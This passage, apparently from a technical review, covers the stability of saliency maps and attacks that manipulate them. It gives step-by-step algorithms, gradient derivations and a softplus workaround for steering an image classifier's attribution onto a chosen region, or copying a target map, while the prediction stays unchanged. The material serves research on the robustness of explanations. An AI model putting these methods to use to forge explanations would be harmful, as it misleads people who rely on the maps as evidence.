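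Some researchers use even fewer than ten draws. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) take two per image in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*. The draws also vary less than one might expect. When Kiourti and colleagues added uniform noise to an image, the distances between the noisy copies and the original clustered around a single value, so hardly any copies were much closer or much farther away. Adding more noise explores a wider area, but the network soon misclassifies the copies. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.04, it classified only about 25 of 1,000 correctly.

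A saliency map that passes a noise test would probably look much the same if the camera's sensor noise had been different. Some maps fail even this test. We learn more about crafted perturbations from a failure than from a pass, because if random noise of a given size disrupts the map without changing the prediction, an attacker limited to perturbations of that size can disrupt it at least as much.

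Stability also doesn't make a map correct. Yeh and colleagues note that a constant map, the same for every image, has the best possible max-sensitivity. They therefore pair the score with "infidelity", the squared gap between the change in output that a map predicts and the actual change when part of the input is altered. Square removal, which they designed to predict the effect of removing random squares from the image, was the most faithful method they tested on ImageNet, with an infidelity of 0.04, but also the least stable, with a max-sensitivity of 1.33. They also found that moderate smoothing improved both scores in most cases, so faithfulness and stability don't always conflict.

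*Meta-evaluating stability measures* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) tested max-sensitivity and a version that averages over neighbours instead of taking the maximum. Both correctly gave perfect scores to the exact explanations of a decision tree. But when random noise replaced the explanations and the predictions, neither measure detected instability. This is odd because two independent draws of noise should be far apart under either formula. The failure may come from how the experiment generated its random maps rather than from the definitions. If a random map was drawn once and reused for every neighbour, a perfect score would be correct, because the map would be completely stable even though it has nothing to do with the model.

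Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that whether a map should be stable depends on its purpose. If a classifier relies partly on background noise, an accurate map of its behaviour will change with that noise. An engineer tracing a fault would want to see these unstable influences, while someone hoping to learn about the subject of the picture needs the parts that the model uses consistently. For the second purpose, they suggest, the explanation may have to be more stable than the model.

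### Noise, compression and scanners in recent studies

Ordinary images undergo disturbances besides independent noise at each pixel. JPEG compression discards fine detail block by block, and a different scanner can shift the colours of a whole picture. Passing a test with random noise is only indirect evidence of how a saliency map responds to either.

Kuturin and colleagues studied a detector that judges whether photographs attached to marketplace reviews are AI-generated. They asked whether a saliency map could serve as evidence when a moderator has to justify rejecting a photograph. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 reordered the importance of the pixels almost arbitrarily, with max-sensitivity values between 0.91 and 1.09. Constant maps, which ignore the detector, scored 0, the best possible value. Stable maps may be particularly hard to produce for this task because the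 traces of generation are spread over the whole frame rather than concentrated in one object.

Their tests of the detector itself show why the prediction should be checked first. They saved 3,000 photographs, half real and half synthetic, under eight compression histories, ranging from a single pass in the WebP format to JPEG at quality 50. For the median image, the detector's estimated probability that it was synthetic changed by only 0.0001. Yet 33 per cent of the images crossed the decision threshold under at least one history. For those images, a change in the map could reflect a change in the classification.

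Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by comparing only images whose decision stayed the same. Their method, *AtomEx*, explains a classifier's decision through a few coloured regions, and they measure how much these regions overlap before and after adding noise, changing the brightness and applying JPEG compression at quality 75. For anyone who reads a map by its bright areas, this overlap is more relevant than whether single pixels survive.

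Noise can also disturb coarse maps. *CF-CAM* (2025) compares variants of Grad-CAM on lung images as noise rises from level 1 to level 10. For Grad-CAM++, which is designed to locate several instances of the same object, structural similarity to the original map fell from around 0.8 to about 0.65, and plain Grad-CAM did worse. The highlighted areas themselves shifted and dispersed. The paper describes this as noise in the gradients used to compute the maps, so the levels do not correspond to a perturbation budget for the image, and the result is weak evidence about noisy scans.

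*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends checking that refined versions of the simple gradient map remain stable across hospitals and laboratories. Otherwise, fine detail in the map may reflect the texture of a particular scanner or stain rather than the biology of the tissue.

*SCORPION* (2025) provides images that would suit such a check. It contains 480 tissue regions, each 800 micrometres square, with ten taken from each of 48 stained slides. Each region has five aligned images, one from each of five scanners made by four manufacturers, for a total of 2,400 images. The dataset was built to test whether models give consistent outputs across scanners, but it could also be used to compare saliency maps directly. Even slight misalignment would lower the top-$k$ overlap, so region shares would be the safer measure.

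## How a perturbation is built to light up a chosen region

An attacker with access to the network's weights can compute how changing each pixel affects the share of attribution in a chosen region, adjust all the pixels slightly to increase that share, and repeat. Ghorbani and colleagues do this while keeping the perturbation within a fixed size limit. Dombrowski and colleagues use a related method to reproduce a complete target map, without capping the change to each pixel.

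### The steps of the attack

The region-targeted attack starts from the unaltered image and a region $\mathcal{A}$. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Compute the saliency map of the current image and $r$, the region share of $\mathcal{A}$.
2. Compute the gradient of $r$ with respect to every input value, which tells how fast the share would rise if that value rose slightly.
3. Raise each value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ if its gradient is positive and lower it by $\alpha$ if its gradient is negative.
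4. If a value is now more than $\epsilon$ away from its original, move it back to the edge of the budget.

With $x^p$ for the image after $p$ iterations, this is

$$x^{p} = \mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{p-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x r(x^{p-1})\big)\Big)$$

Ghorbani and colleagues ran 300 iterations with $\alpha = 0.5$, producing one image per iteration. Among the images that keep the original label, the algorithm returns the one with the largest region share.

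Step 3 uses only the sign of the gradient because the budget limits the change in each value to at most $\alpha$. If the share responds roughly linearly to small changes, it grows most when every value moves by the full $\alpha$ in the direction that increases it, regardless of how much influence that value has.

With a budget of $\epsilon = 8$, an input value of 128 reaches 136 after 16 iterations if its gradient stays positive, and step 4 then holds it there. The other 284 iterations are useful because the gradients change as the image changes. A value that first helped the region by rising may later help by falling, and 284 iterations are enough to cross the full range from 120 to 136 eight times. All values are multiples of 0.5, so saving the result as an 8-bit file would round some of them, which could weaken the effect. The printed algorithm has no step to handle this rounding.

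The four steps do not use the network's prediction, so they do not correct the image if confidence falls. The algorithm checks the label only when it picks the final image, and so enforces only the weak form of the prediction-preserving condition. In practice, confidence seems to have held up well. Ghorbani and colleagues report no significant change in it under their attacks, and in three examples of the centre-of-mass attack at $\epsilon = 8$ the network became more confident of the original label. Picking the best image rather than the last one also guards against overshooting, since a step of fixed size may not raise the share.

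### The gradient of the region share

For the simple gradient map, a short calculation gives the gradient that step 2 needs. Let $g = \nabla_x S_c$ be the gradient of the class score, let $M$ be the sum of its absolute values over the whole image, and let $M_{\mathcal A}$ be the same sum inside the region:

$$M = \sum_i |g_i|, \qquad M_{\mathcal A} = \sum_{i\in\mathcal A} |g_i|, \qquad r = \frac{M_{\mathcal A}}{M}$$

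When input value $j$ changes, $g_i$ changes at the rate $H_{ij} = \partial^2 S_c / \partial x_i \partial x_j$. The square table of all these second derivatives is the Hessian, $H$. If $g_i$ is positive, its absolute value changes at the same rate, and if $g_i$ is negative, at the opposite rate. With $s_i$ for the sign of $g_i$,

$$\frac{\partial |g_i|}{\partial x_j} = s_i H_{ij}$$

Adding this up over all $i$ gives $\nabla M = Hs$. Adding it up only over the region gives $\nabla M_{\mathcal A} = Hs_{\mathcal A}$, where $s_{\mathcal A}$ contains the signs inside the region and zeros everywhere else. The quotient rule then yields

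$$\nabla r = \frac{M\,\nabla M_{\mathcal A} - M_{\mathcal A}\nabla M}{M^2} = \frac{Hs_{\mathcal A} - r\,Hs}{M}$$

The direction $Hs_{\mathcal A}$ increases the total inside the region. Subtracting $r\,Hs$ removes the effect on the map as a whole, because brightening every pixel by the same proportion does not change the region's share of the total.

The result also equals $Hv/M$, where $v_i$ is $(1-r)s_i$ inside the region and $-r s_i$ outside it. While the region's share $r$ is small, the weights are larger inside the region, so the attack mainly brightens it. Once the region holds most of the attribution, the weights are larger outside, and the attack mainly dims the rest of the saliency map.

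A score that depends on only two pixels is enough to see the formula at work. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the changes in the two pixels from their original values, and let

$$S = 3x_1 + x_2 + 5x_1^2 - 10x_1x_2 + 15x_2^2$$

At the start the gradient is $(3, 1)$, so pixel 2, the chosen region, has 25 per cent of the attribution. The rows of the Hessian are $(10, -10)$ and $(-10, 30)$, which gives $Hs_{\mathcal A} = (-10, 30)$ and $Hs = (0, 20)$. The gradient of the share is therefore

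$$\nabla r = \frac{(-10, 30) - 0.25\,(0, 20)}{4} = (-2.5,\ 6.25)$$

The attacker should lower pixel 1 and raise pixel 2. If each changes by 0.03, the gradient of the score becomes $(2.4, 2.2)$, the region's share rises to 48 per cent, and the score falls by 0.033. Random-sign noise of the same size has four possible sign patterns, and the region's average share across them is still 25 per cent.

For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the Hessian has nearly 23 billion entries. The attacker doesn't have to compute them all, because the formula uses only the product of the Hessian and a single vector. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, compute such products in training with two backward passes. The first gives the gradient, which they multiply by a vector to get a single number, and the second differentiates that number. With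 the same method, 300 iterations of the region attack take about 600 backward passes, comparable to training the network on several hundred pictures. Attacking integrated gradients takes far more computation, because each map is a sum of many gradients.

### The top-k and centre-of-mass attacks

The two attacks without a chosen destination run through the same loop with a different objective in place of $r$. Both objectives depend on weighted sums of the normalised scores, $\sum_i c_i I_i$, whose gradient has the same form as before:

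$$\nabla \sum_i c_i I_i = \frac{1}{M}\,H\Big(c \odot s - \big(\textstyle\sum_i c_i I_i\big)\,s\Big)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Setting $c_i$ to 1 inside the region and 0 outside it recovers the formula for the region share.

In the top-k attack, $c_i$ is −1 for the $k$ pixels that originally scored highest and 0 for the rest. Because the scores sum to one, lowering the share of those pixels raises the share of the others, so the top-k attack is a region attack whose region is everything outside the original top $k$. With $k = 1{,}000$, that region is about 98 per cent of the picture and includes pixels right next to those that lose attribution.

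The centre-of-mass attack maximises the distance between the current centre $C(x^p)$ and the original one. If $u$ is the direction in which the centre has moved so far, the weight $c_i$ is the position of pixel $i$ measured along $u$. Pixels farthest in that direction have the largest weights, so the attack tends to keep moving the centre in its initial direction, which the attacker doesn't choose. At the start the centre has not moved and $u$ is undefined, so an implementation needs a small initial disturbance, which the printed algorithm omits.

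On the 512 ImageNet images, the two attacks lowered the top-1,000 overlap and the rank correlation by similar amounts. An attacker who only wants to make the map useless could therefore use either, but needs the region objective to make a person look at a particular spot.

### Why a ReLU network gives the attacker no direction

For many image networks, the formula for $\nabla r$ gives zero because they use ReLU. ReLU has a slope of 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the bend. As long as no neuron crosses its bend, the whole network is a weighted sum of the pixels, with a constant gradient and a Hessian of zero. Since the sign of zero is zero, step 3 would leave the picture unchanged even after 300 iterations.

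*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes the prediction of a ReLU network as piecewise linear and its attribution as piecewise constant. As the picture changes, the map stays constant until a neuron crosses the bend in its ReLU, and then it jumps. Between jumps the map's gradient is zero, which gives an attacker no direction in which to change the picture but doesn't make the map stable.

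The problem affects saliency methods unequally. Dombrowski and colleagues note that the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation do not explicitly depend on ReLU's second derivative. There is also an exception for maps of the training loss instead of the raw class score, because softmax is curved even if the network before it is not. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* gives the Hessian of the loss in that case as

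$$W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W^\top$$

where $p$ contains the class probabilities and the columns of $W$ are the gradients of the raw scores. The part in brackets shrinks towards zero as one probability approaches 1, so on confidently classified pictures even this exception would be of limited use to an attacker.

Both groups get round the problem by replacing ReLU with softplus while they search for the perturbation:

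$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

Softplus stays close to ReLU far from the bend but smooths the bend itself. Its slope rises gradually from 0 to 1, so the gradient changes smoothly instead of in jumps, and a larger $\beta$ makes these changes steeper and shorter. The second derivative reaches its maximum, $\beta/4$, at the bend. The table compares the two ends of the range of $\beta$ that Dombrowski and colleagues usually use.

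| | ReLU | Softplus, β = 10 | Softplus, β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap from ReLU | 0 | 0.069 | 0.0069 |
| Second derivative at the bend | undefined | 2.5 | 25 |
| Second derivative at an input of 0.1 | 0 | 1.97 | 0.0045 |

With $\beta = 10$, a neuron whose input is 0.1 away from the bend still contributes to the Hessian, so the attacker gets information about neurons that a somewhat larger change could switch on or off. However, the maps of this smoother network differ from those of the real one. With $\beta = 100$, the maps are close to the real ones, but a neuron contributes almost nothing unless its input is very near the bend.

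Dombrowski and colleagues therefore raise $\beta$ gradually over the $T$ steps of the attack:

$$\beta(t) = \beta_0\left(\frac{\beta_e}{\beta_0}\right)^{t/T}$$

The value of $\beta$ rises from $\beta_0 = 10$ to $\beta_e = 100$ and is about 32 halfway through. The search begins on a smooth surface, where directions are easy to find, and finishes on one that resembles the real network. They got slightly better results with this gradual rise but describe it as not essential. For layer-wise relevance propagation, it brought no speed-up, and they left it out. For one network, DenseNet-121, they raised $\beta$ from 30 to 300 instead, because the softplus maps did not look like the ReLU maps at lower values.

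Softplus replaces ReLU only during the search for the perturbation. Dombrowski and colleagues test the final image on the original ReLU network, and Ghorbani and colleagues report that perturbations found with softplus also work on the ReLU network. Without that check, the result might apply only to a smoother network that isn't used in practice.

### The truck and the cloud

The 2017 version of *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* has only the top-k and centre-of-mass attacks. The later version, published at AAAI in 2019, adds the region attack. This may be why Dombrowski and colleagues, who cite the paper with its 2017 date, describe its manipulations as untargeted.

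The main example is a photograph that the network correctly classifies as a trailer truck. Ghorbani and colleagues chose a cloud above the truck as the target region and outlined it with SLIC, an algorithm that divides a picture into patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. At $\epsilon = 8$, the attack shifted the map's focus to the cloud with the simple gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, and the network still classified the picture as a trailer truck. Someone who saw only the altered picture and its map might well conclude that the network recognises trucks by the sky behind them.

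A cloud is a more troubling target than a plain square because a map that highlights a recognisable thing looks like an explanation, though a strange one, while a bright square would look like a software fault. The changed pixels do not have to lie in the cloud. The perturbation budget covers the whole picture, and the cloud's share of the total saliency can rise because the truck's saliency scores fall.

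The truck is only one example, though, and the appendix adds one more, in which the most salient object changes while the label stays the same. The paper doesn't give the cloud's share of the attribution before and after, or any averages. *DANCE* (2020), which proposes a way to make maps more robust, shows that the chosen region can be the same in every image, and uses the 4 by 4 pixels in the bottom right corner. That is 0.03 per cent of a 224 by 224 picture, so even 1 per cent of the attribution would have been a striking result. But *DANCE* measured the attack by the distance between the old and new maps divided by the distance between the pictures, which doesn't show whether the corner lit up.

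The published evidence shows that the original region attack can work at $\epsilon = 8$, but not how often. The clearest success rate for a chosen region is still the 99.8 per cent that Hahnemann and colleagues achieved with a bright square, though their Grad-CAM maps were much coarser than the maps of the truck.

### Copying a complete map

Dombrowski and colleagues put both of the attacker's wishes into one loss function, which they make as small as possible:

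$$\mathcal{L} = \big\|h(x_{\mathrm{adv}}) - h^t\big\|^2 + \gamma\,\big\|g(x_{\mathrm{adv}}) - g(x)\big\|^2$$

Here $h$ is the saliency method, $h^t$ is the target map, and $g$ is the network's output vector, whereas above $g$ was the gradient. The first term shrinks as the map approaches the target, and the second shrinks as the output approaches its original value. $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second term. If $h$ is the plain gradient of the class score, with signs and without normalisation, the gradient of the first term is $2H(h - h^t)$. This is again the Hessian times one vector, so the attack has the same problem in ReLU networks and needs the same fix.

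The attack changes the picture by ordinary gradient descent. After each step, it moves any pixel value outside the valid intensity range back into it. Unlike steps that use only the gradient's sign, gradient descent changes each value in proportion to its effect on the loss, so influential pixels change more. The loss has no term that limits the size of the perturbation, and there is no cap on the change to any single pixel. The picture stays close to the original because the search starts there and takes small steps.

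The supplement lists a weight of $10^{11}$ for the map's error and $10^{6}$ for the second term. It labels the smaller weight as the one for the images, but the loss has no image term, so this weight probably applies to the network's output.

The main experiment used VGG-16, a widely used network for ImageNet, and 100 randomly selected images for each of six saliency methods. In every run, two random test images played different parts: the map of one became the target, and the attack altered the other. Besides the simple gradient, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, the methods were:

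- gradient times input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value;
- guided backpropagation, which sets negative components of the gradient to zero on their way back through the network;
- pattern attribution, which multiplies the network's weights by patterns learned from the training data before passing the signal back.

Most of these attacks took 1,500 iterations. The attack on integrated gradients took only 500, but each map required gradients at 30 points, so it computed about 15,000 gradients for the maps alone.

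In the paper's leading example, a perturbed dog picture produces the saliency maps of a cat picture under all six methods. Across the 100 runs per method, the altered maps closely resemble their targets by structural similarity, Pearson's correlation and mean squared error. The paper shows these scores as box plots, not as a table of averages, and the images from every run are also published. The perturbations never changed the predicted class and barely changed the output vector.

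Random pairs of photographs are much better evidence than a few chosen pictures. But photographs tend to have their subject near the middle, so the maps of two random photographs may be somewhat similar before any attack. The similarity between the original map and the target would have been a useful baseline. The map that spells out a sentence doesn't have this problem, because no photograph's map would spell one out by chance.

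The attack also worked on other networks, with scores that Dombrowski and colleagues call comparable. It took 4,000 iterations on AlexNet and 2,000 each on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. For these networks they kept the raw class scores nearly constant instead of the probabilities. They compared networks using only the simple gradient. On CIFAR-10 they attacked layer-wise relevance propagation in a VGG-16 with about 92 per cent accuracy and show two example pictures. The results therefore don't cover every combination of the six methods, four networks and two datasets.

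Later summaries sometimes claim more than the experiments showed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says that the two papers also constructed such perturbations for Grad-CAM, and that they could change the map by arbitrarily large amounts. Neither group attacked Grad-CAM, although Hahnemann and colleagues have since shown that it can be steered too. If a map has no negative scores and sums to one, its absolute changes can total at most 2, so they cannot be arbitrarily large.

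The main differences between the two procedures are these:

| | Ghorbani and colleagues, region attack | Dombrowski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A large share of attribution in one region | A complete target map |
| Limit on the perturbation | At most ε for each input value | No fixed cap |
| Prediction | Label check at the end | Term in the loss for the whole output |
| Search | 300 signed steps of 0.5 | 500 to 4,000 steps of gradient descent |
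| Evidence | Individual examples | 100 images for each method, plus other networks |

The attack on complete maps has no fixed budget, so its success does not show that it would succeed at $\epsilon = 8$. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* ran a version of the attack under caps of 2, 4, 8 and 16, on 1,000 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50 network. However, it measured how far the maps moved from the originals, not how close they came to their targets.

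Another experiment in the same paper used 200 ImageNet images to test whether a perturbation made for one saliency method also affects another. The researchers crafted perturbations against the simple gradient map and then examined other saliency maps of the altered images. The integrated gradients map also changed, and in an example with a cap of 4, the effect on the two maps was similar. An attacker may therefore not need to know which of the two methods the victim uses, and can craft the perturbation against the one that requires less computation.

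### A bright region as a target map

An attacker who wants to light up a region can also use the method for complete maps. The simplest target spreads the attribution evenly over the $n$ pixels of the region, so that each has a score of $1/n$, and gives every other pixel zero. If $h$ is the current map, again without negative scores and summing to one, the squared distance to this target is

$$\|h - h^t\|^2 = \sum_{i\in\mathcal A}\Big(h_i - \frac1n\Big)^2 + \sum_{i\notin\mathcal A} h_i^2$$

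Multiplying out the first sum and collecting terms gives

$$\|h - h^t\|^2 = \sum_i h_i^2 \;-\; \frac{2}{n}\,r \;+\; \frac1n$$

The last term is constant, and the middle one falls as the region share $r$ rises. So an attacker who minimises the distance to an evenly lit region is maximising the region share with a penalty of $\sum_i h_i^2$, which is large when a few pixels hold most of the attribution and small when the map is even.

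In the earlier example with eight pixels, region B began with 30 per cent of the attribution, and the squared distance from that map to the target, an evenly lit B, was 0.247. After the swap of A and B, region B has 70 per cent and the squared distance falls to 0.047. If another attack put all the attribution on a single pixel of B, the region's share would be 100 per cent, but the squared distance to the target would be 0.75, about three times the original map's.

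The best objective for an attacker depends on whether a program or a person will look at the map. A program that adds up the scores in each part of the picture would count the single bright pixel as a complete success. A person would see one dot on a dark background and suspect a fault, so the attacker would need the penalty, or a target copied from a natural map, to persuade them. The region objective is less restrictive than matching a target, because a map that matches the target exactly also has a region share of 100 per cent, while many maps with that share do not match the target. This freedom should make the region objective easier to satisfy at a small budget.

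### Variants with other constraints

Later work varies what the attacker may change and has to know. According to *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026), Huang and colleagues developed a "focus-shifting" attack in 2023 that redirects saliency to regions the attacker specifies while keeping the prediction consistent. This is the same goal as in the truck example. Babadi and Karimipour apply the idea to CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

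A budget of $\epsilon$ allows a small change to every pixel, whereas sparse attacks change as few inputs as possible. *Sparse Attacks for Manipulating Explanations in Deep Neural Network Models* (Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2023) compares its algorithm with a standard iterative attack that also limits the number of changed inputs. On both images and tabular data, the new algorithm changed fewer inputs yet moved the explanation further from the original, without changing the prediction. It could also hide the $k$ most important features by altering fewer than $k$ inputs.

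A perturbation can hide $k$ features with fewer than $k$ changes because one well-chosen change can lower the scores of several features at once. An off-diagonal entry $H_{ij}$ of the Hessian gives the effect of changing one input on the score of another. In the two-pixel example, lowering only pixel 1 by 0.03 changes the gradient from $(3, 1)$ to $(2.7, 1.3)$, so both pixels' scores change.

Babadi and Karimipour say the sparse attacks have effects similar to focus-shifting, but the hiding result is closer to the top-k attack because it removes attribution from certain features without specifying where it should go. In a photograph, the number of changed inputs is a poor measure of how visible the change is, since one pixel that turns from black to white can be easier to spot than a faint change everywhere. Sparsity makes more sense for tabular data such as a loan application, where an applicant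 might be able to misstate two entries but not all twenty.

The gradient-based procedures above require the attacker to differentiate through the network. In *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022) instead search for the perturbation with an evolutionary algorithm, using only the network's raw output scores and the saliency map.

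## Why a crafted perturbation does what noise of the same size cannot

Random-sign noise changes every input value by the full budget $\epsilon$, so no crafted perturbation under the same cap can be larger. For an image with $d$ input values, neither can be longer than $\epsilon\sqrt d$. The crafted perturbation moves the map farther because of its direction, which matters so much because an image has so many input values.

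### How the gradient responds to a small change

Ghorbani and colleagues analyse the simple gradient map with a first-order approximation. For a class score $S$ with Hessian $H$, a small perturbation $\delta$ changes the gradient by roughly

$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

Each row of $H$ describes how changes to the input affect one pixel's gradient. These effects mostly cancel when the signs of the changes are random, but an attacker can choose the signs so that the effects add up.

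A perturbation can move a saliency map only if the model is non-linear. In a linear model, $S = w^\top x$, the Hessian is zero and the map is $w$ for every image, so no perturbation can change it. Ordinary adversarial examples can still change the predictions of a linear model with many inputs.

The simplest non-linear case in the paper is a single unit, $S = g(w^\top x)$, where $g$ is a smooth activation function. Its gradient is $g'(w^\top x)\,w$, and the relative change in the score of pixel $i$ is

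$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla S)_i} = \frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}\; w^\top\delta$$

If the attacker sets $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, then $w^\top\delta$ equals $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that the relative change grows with the number of input values.

But the right-hand side doesn't depend on $i$, so every pixel's score changes by the same proportion. The same paper normalises its maps to sum to one, which removes the change. The top-k overlap, the rank correlation and every region share also stay the same. The model shows how strongly aligned signs can act on one unit, but it can't show attribution moving from one place to another, which takes at least two units that respond to different parts of the image.

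### Two units that look at different regions

Consider the score

$$S = \mathrm{softplus}(u^\top x) + \mathrm{softplus}(v^\top x)$$

with $\beta = 1$. The weights $u$ cover region A and the weights $v$ cover region B. Each region has 10,000 input values, and every weight is either $+0.01$ or $-0.01$. For the original image, $u^\top x = 1$ and $v^\top x = -1$.

The slope of softplus is 0.731 at an input of 1 and 0.269 at an input of −1. Region A therefore holds 73 per cent of the attribution and region B 27 per cent.

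Now let $\epsilon = 0.02$ on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 5 on the 0 to 255 scale. Random-sign noise adds 10,000 terms of $+0.0002$ or $-0.0002$ to each sum. Most of them cancel, so the typical total is $0.0002 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.02$. An attacker can instead change each value in A against the sign of its weight and each value in B with the sign of its weight. The terms within each sum then all have the same sign, so A's sum falls and B's rises by $0.0002 \times 10{,}000 = 2$.

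| | Original | Random-sign noise | Aligned signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u^\top x$ | 1 | 1 ± 0.02 | −1 |
| $v^\top x$ | −1 | −1 ± 0.02 | 1 |
| Region share of A | 73% | 73% ± 0.3 points | 27% |
| Class score $S$ | 1.627 | 1.627 ± 0.016 | 1.627 |

The attack swaps the two regions' shares without changing the score. To shift each sum by 2, noise would typically need 100 times the amplitude. That would mean changing values by 2 when they can only lie between 0 and 1.

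The first-order formula correctly predicts that A's share will fall, but its figure of 34 per cent underestimates the change. Its error is larger in a ReLU network, where the Hessian is zero away from the bends, but the same counting still applies. With ReLU in place of softplus, only the first unit is active at first, so region A has all of the attribution. Noise shifts the two sums by about 0.02, so neither unit crosses its bend and the map doesn't change. The attack switches the first unit off and the second on, which gives B all of the attribution. The score is 1 both before and after the attack.

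A real network has many units, and some of them lie close to their bends. If many such units had inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the same noise would switch about 0.8 per cent of them on or off. An attacker could switch any one of them but usually could not switch all of them as desired, because units that share pixels may need the same pixel changed in opposite directions.

### Why noise reorders pixels but leaves regions alone

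The two-unit model doesn't explain everything noise does. In the model, noise changes all the scores in a region by the same factor, so the pixels within a region keep their order. But on ImageNet, noise pushed most of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels out of the top 1,000.

A model in which every input value has its own curvature behaves more like that. Let $t_i$ be the change in value $i$, and let

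$$S = \sum_i \Big(w_i t_i + \tfrac{1}{8}\,c_i t_i^2\Big)$$

with weights of $+0.01$ or $-0.01$ as before, again 10,000 values in each region, and $c_i$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$. Within each region, let $c_i$ be $+1$ for half of the values with positive weights and half of those with negative weights. The gradient for value $i$ is $w_i + c_i t_i/4$. All the scores start at 0.01, and each region holds half of the attribution.

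At $\epsilon = 0.02$, noise randomly changes each score to 0.005 or 0.015. Any slight differences in the original scores would then have very little effect on which pixels rank highest. But each region's share typically changes by only 0.2 percentage points, because the gains and losses within the region cancel.

An attacker can raise every score in A to 0.015 and lower every score in B to 0.005. Region A's share rises to 75 per cent and $S$ stays the same. No score has changed by more than it did under noise, and the distance between the old and new gradients is the same as it was under noise.

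Trained networks probably have both kinds of curvature. Units that respond to large areas let an attacker change many scores together, and curvature that varies from pixel to pixel lets noise scramble the fine detail.

### Counting the curved directions

The Hessian's eigenvalues allow a more general comparison. $H$ has $d$ perpendicular eigenvectors. A short step along one of them changes the gradient by the length of the step times the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. Random signs spread the perturbation evenly, on average, over all these directions, so the mean squared change in the gradient is

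$$\mathbb{E}\,\|H\delta\|^2 = \epsilon^2\sum_{i=1}^{d}\lambda_i^2$$

A perturbation of the same length that lies entirely along the most curved direction produces a squared change of

$$\max_{\|\delta\| = \epsilon\sqrt d}\|H\delta\|^2 = \epsilon^2\, d\,\lambda_{\max}^2$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value. Let $m = \sum_i\lambda_i^2/\lambda_{\max}^2$. If $m$ directions were equally curved and all the others flat, the sum would be the same, so $m$ is roughly the number of directions that matter. The worst perturbation then changes the gradient $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as much as noise does.

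In the two-unit model, $d$ is 20,000 and $m$ is 2, which gives the factor of 100 found above. In the model with separate curvatures, $m$ equals $d$ and the factor is 1. For two common image sizes, the factor would be:

| Number of equally curved directions, $m$ | CIFAR-10 image (3,072 values) | 224 by 224 colour image (150,528 values) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 388 |
| 10 | 18 | 123 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 39 |
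| 1,000 | 1.8 | 12 |

*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) provides some evidence that $m$ is small, reporting that only a few eigenvalues of the Hessian are large. However, this is the Hessian of the training loss, while most of the attacked maps use the raw class score. The paper's proposed training penalty, $\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, is the same sum that sets the average effect of noise.

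The difference between the loss and the raw class score matters because a ReLU network is linear except where its units switch on or off, so elsewhere only softmax makes the loss curve. The Hessian of the loss then has fewer non-zero eigenvalues than there are classes, so at most nine for a ten-class network. Softmax alone would therefore produce only a few large eigenvalues, whatever the Hessian of the class score looks like. The evidence is consistent with a few strongly curved directions, but it doesn't establish that they exist for saliency maps computed from raw scores.

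Noise and attack can also be compared without assuming anything about eigenvalues. If $\nabla r$ is the gradient of a region's share $r$, then to first order noise typically changes the share by $\epsilon\|\nabla r\|_2$ and the best attack changes it by $\epsilon\|\nabla r\|_1$, where $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the ordinary length of a vector and $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The ratio of the attack's change to the noise's lies between 1 and $\sqrt d$, and it is large whenever many input values affect the share. If the entries of $\nabla r$ followed a bell curve, the ratio for a 224 by 224 colour image would be about 310.

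This explains how the attack on the model with separate curvatures could move a quarter of the attribution without changing the gradient any more than noise did. To move attribution, the attacker needs many input values that can each slightly increase the chosen region's attribution, but doesn't need a few dominant eigenvalues.

### When the cap on each pixel holds the attack back

The formula for the worst direction assumes a perturbation of a given total length. A budget of $\epsilon$ also limits each value separately, so an attacker can reach the formula's maximum only if the most curved direction changes every input value by the same amount, up or down. The two-unit model meets this condition because all its weights have the same size.

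Suppose instead that the most curved direction of a 224 by 224 image depends on just 100 input values, all equally. The attacker can move each of those values by $\epsilon$, for a total step of $10\epsilon$ in that direction. The formula gives a step of $388\epsilon$ because it also counts the other 150,428 values, which contribute nothing. Noise typically moves the image by $\epsilon$ along any given direction, so the attacker moves it 10 times as far along this one. For a direction whose entries follow a bell curve, the cap of $\epsilon$ per value shortens the attacker's step by only a fifth from the $388\epsilon$ maximum.

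Keeping the prediction the same costs the attacker something too, as does the limited range of pixel values. A black pixel can't become darker.

Ghorbani and colleagues use the one-unit model to derive the effect of image size. They assume that the norms of the input and weight vectors stay fixed as the number of inputs grows. If a weight vector of norm 1 has $d$ entries of equal magnitude, their absolute values sum to $\sqrt d$. The effect of a perturbation whose signs match those of the weights therefore grows with $\sqrt d$, while the effect of noise stays constant.

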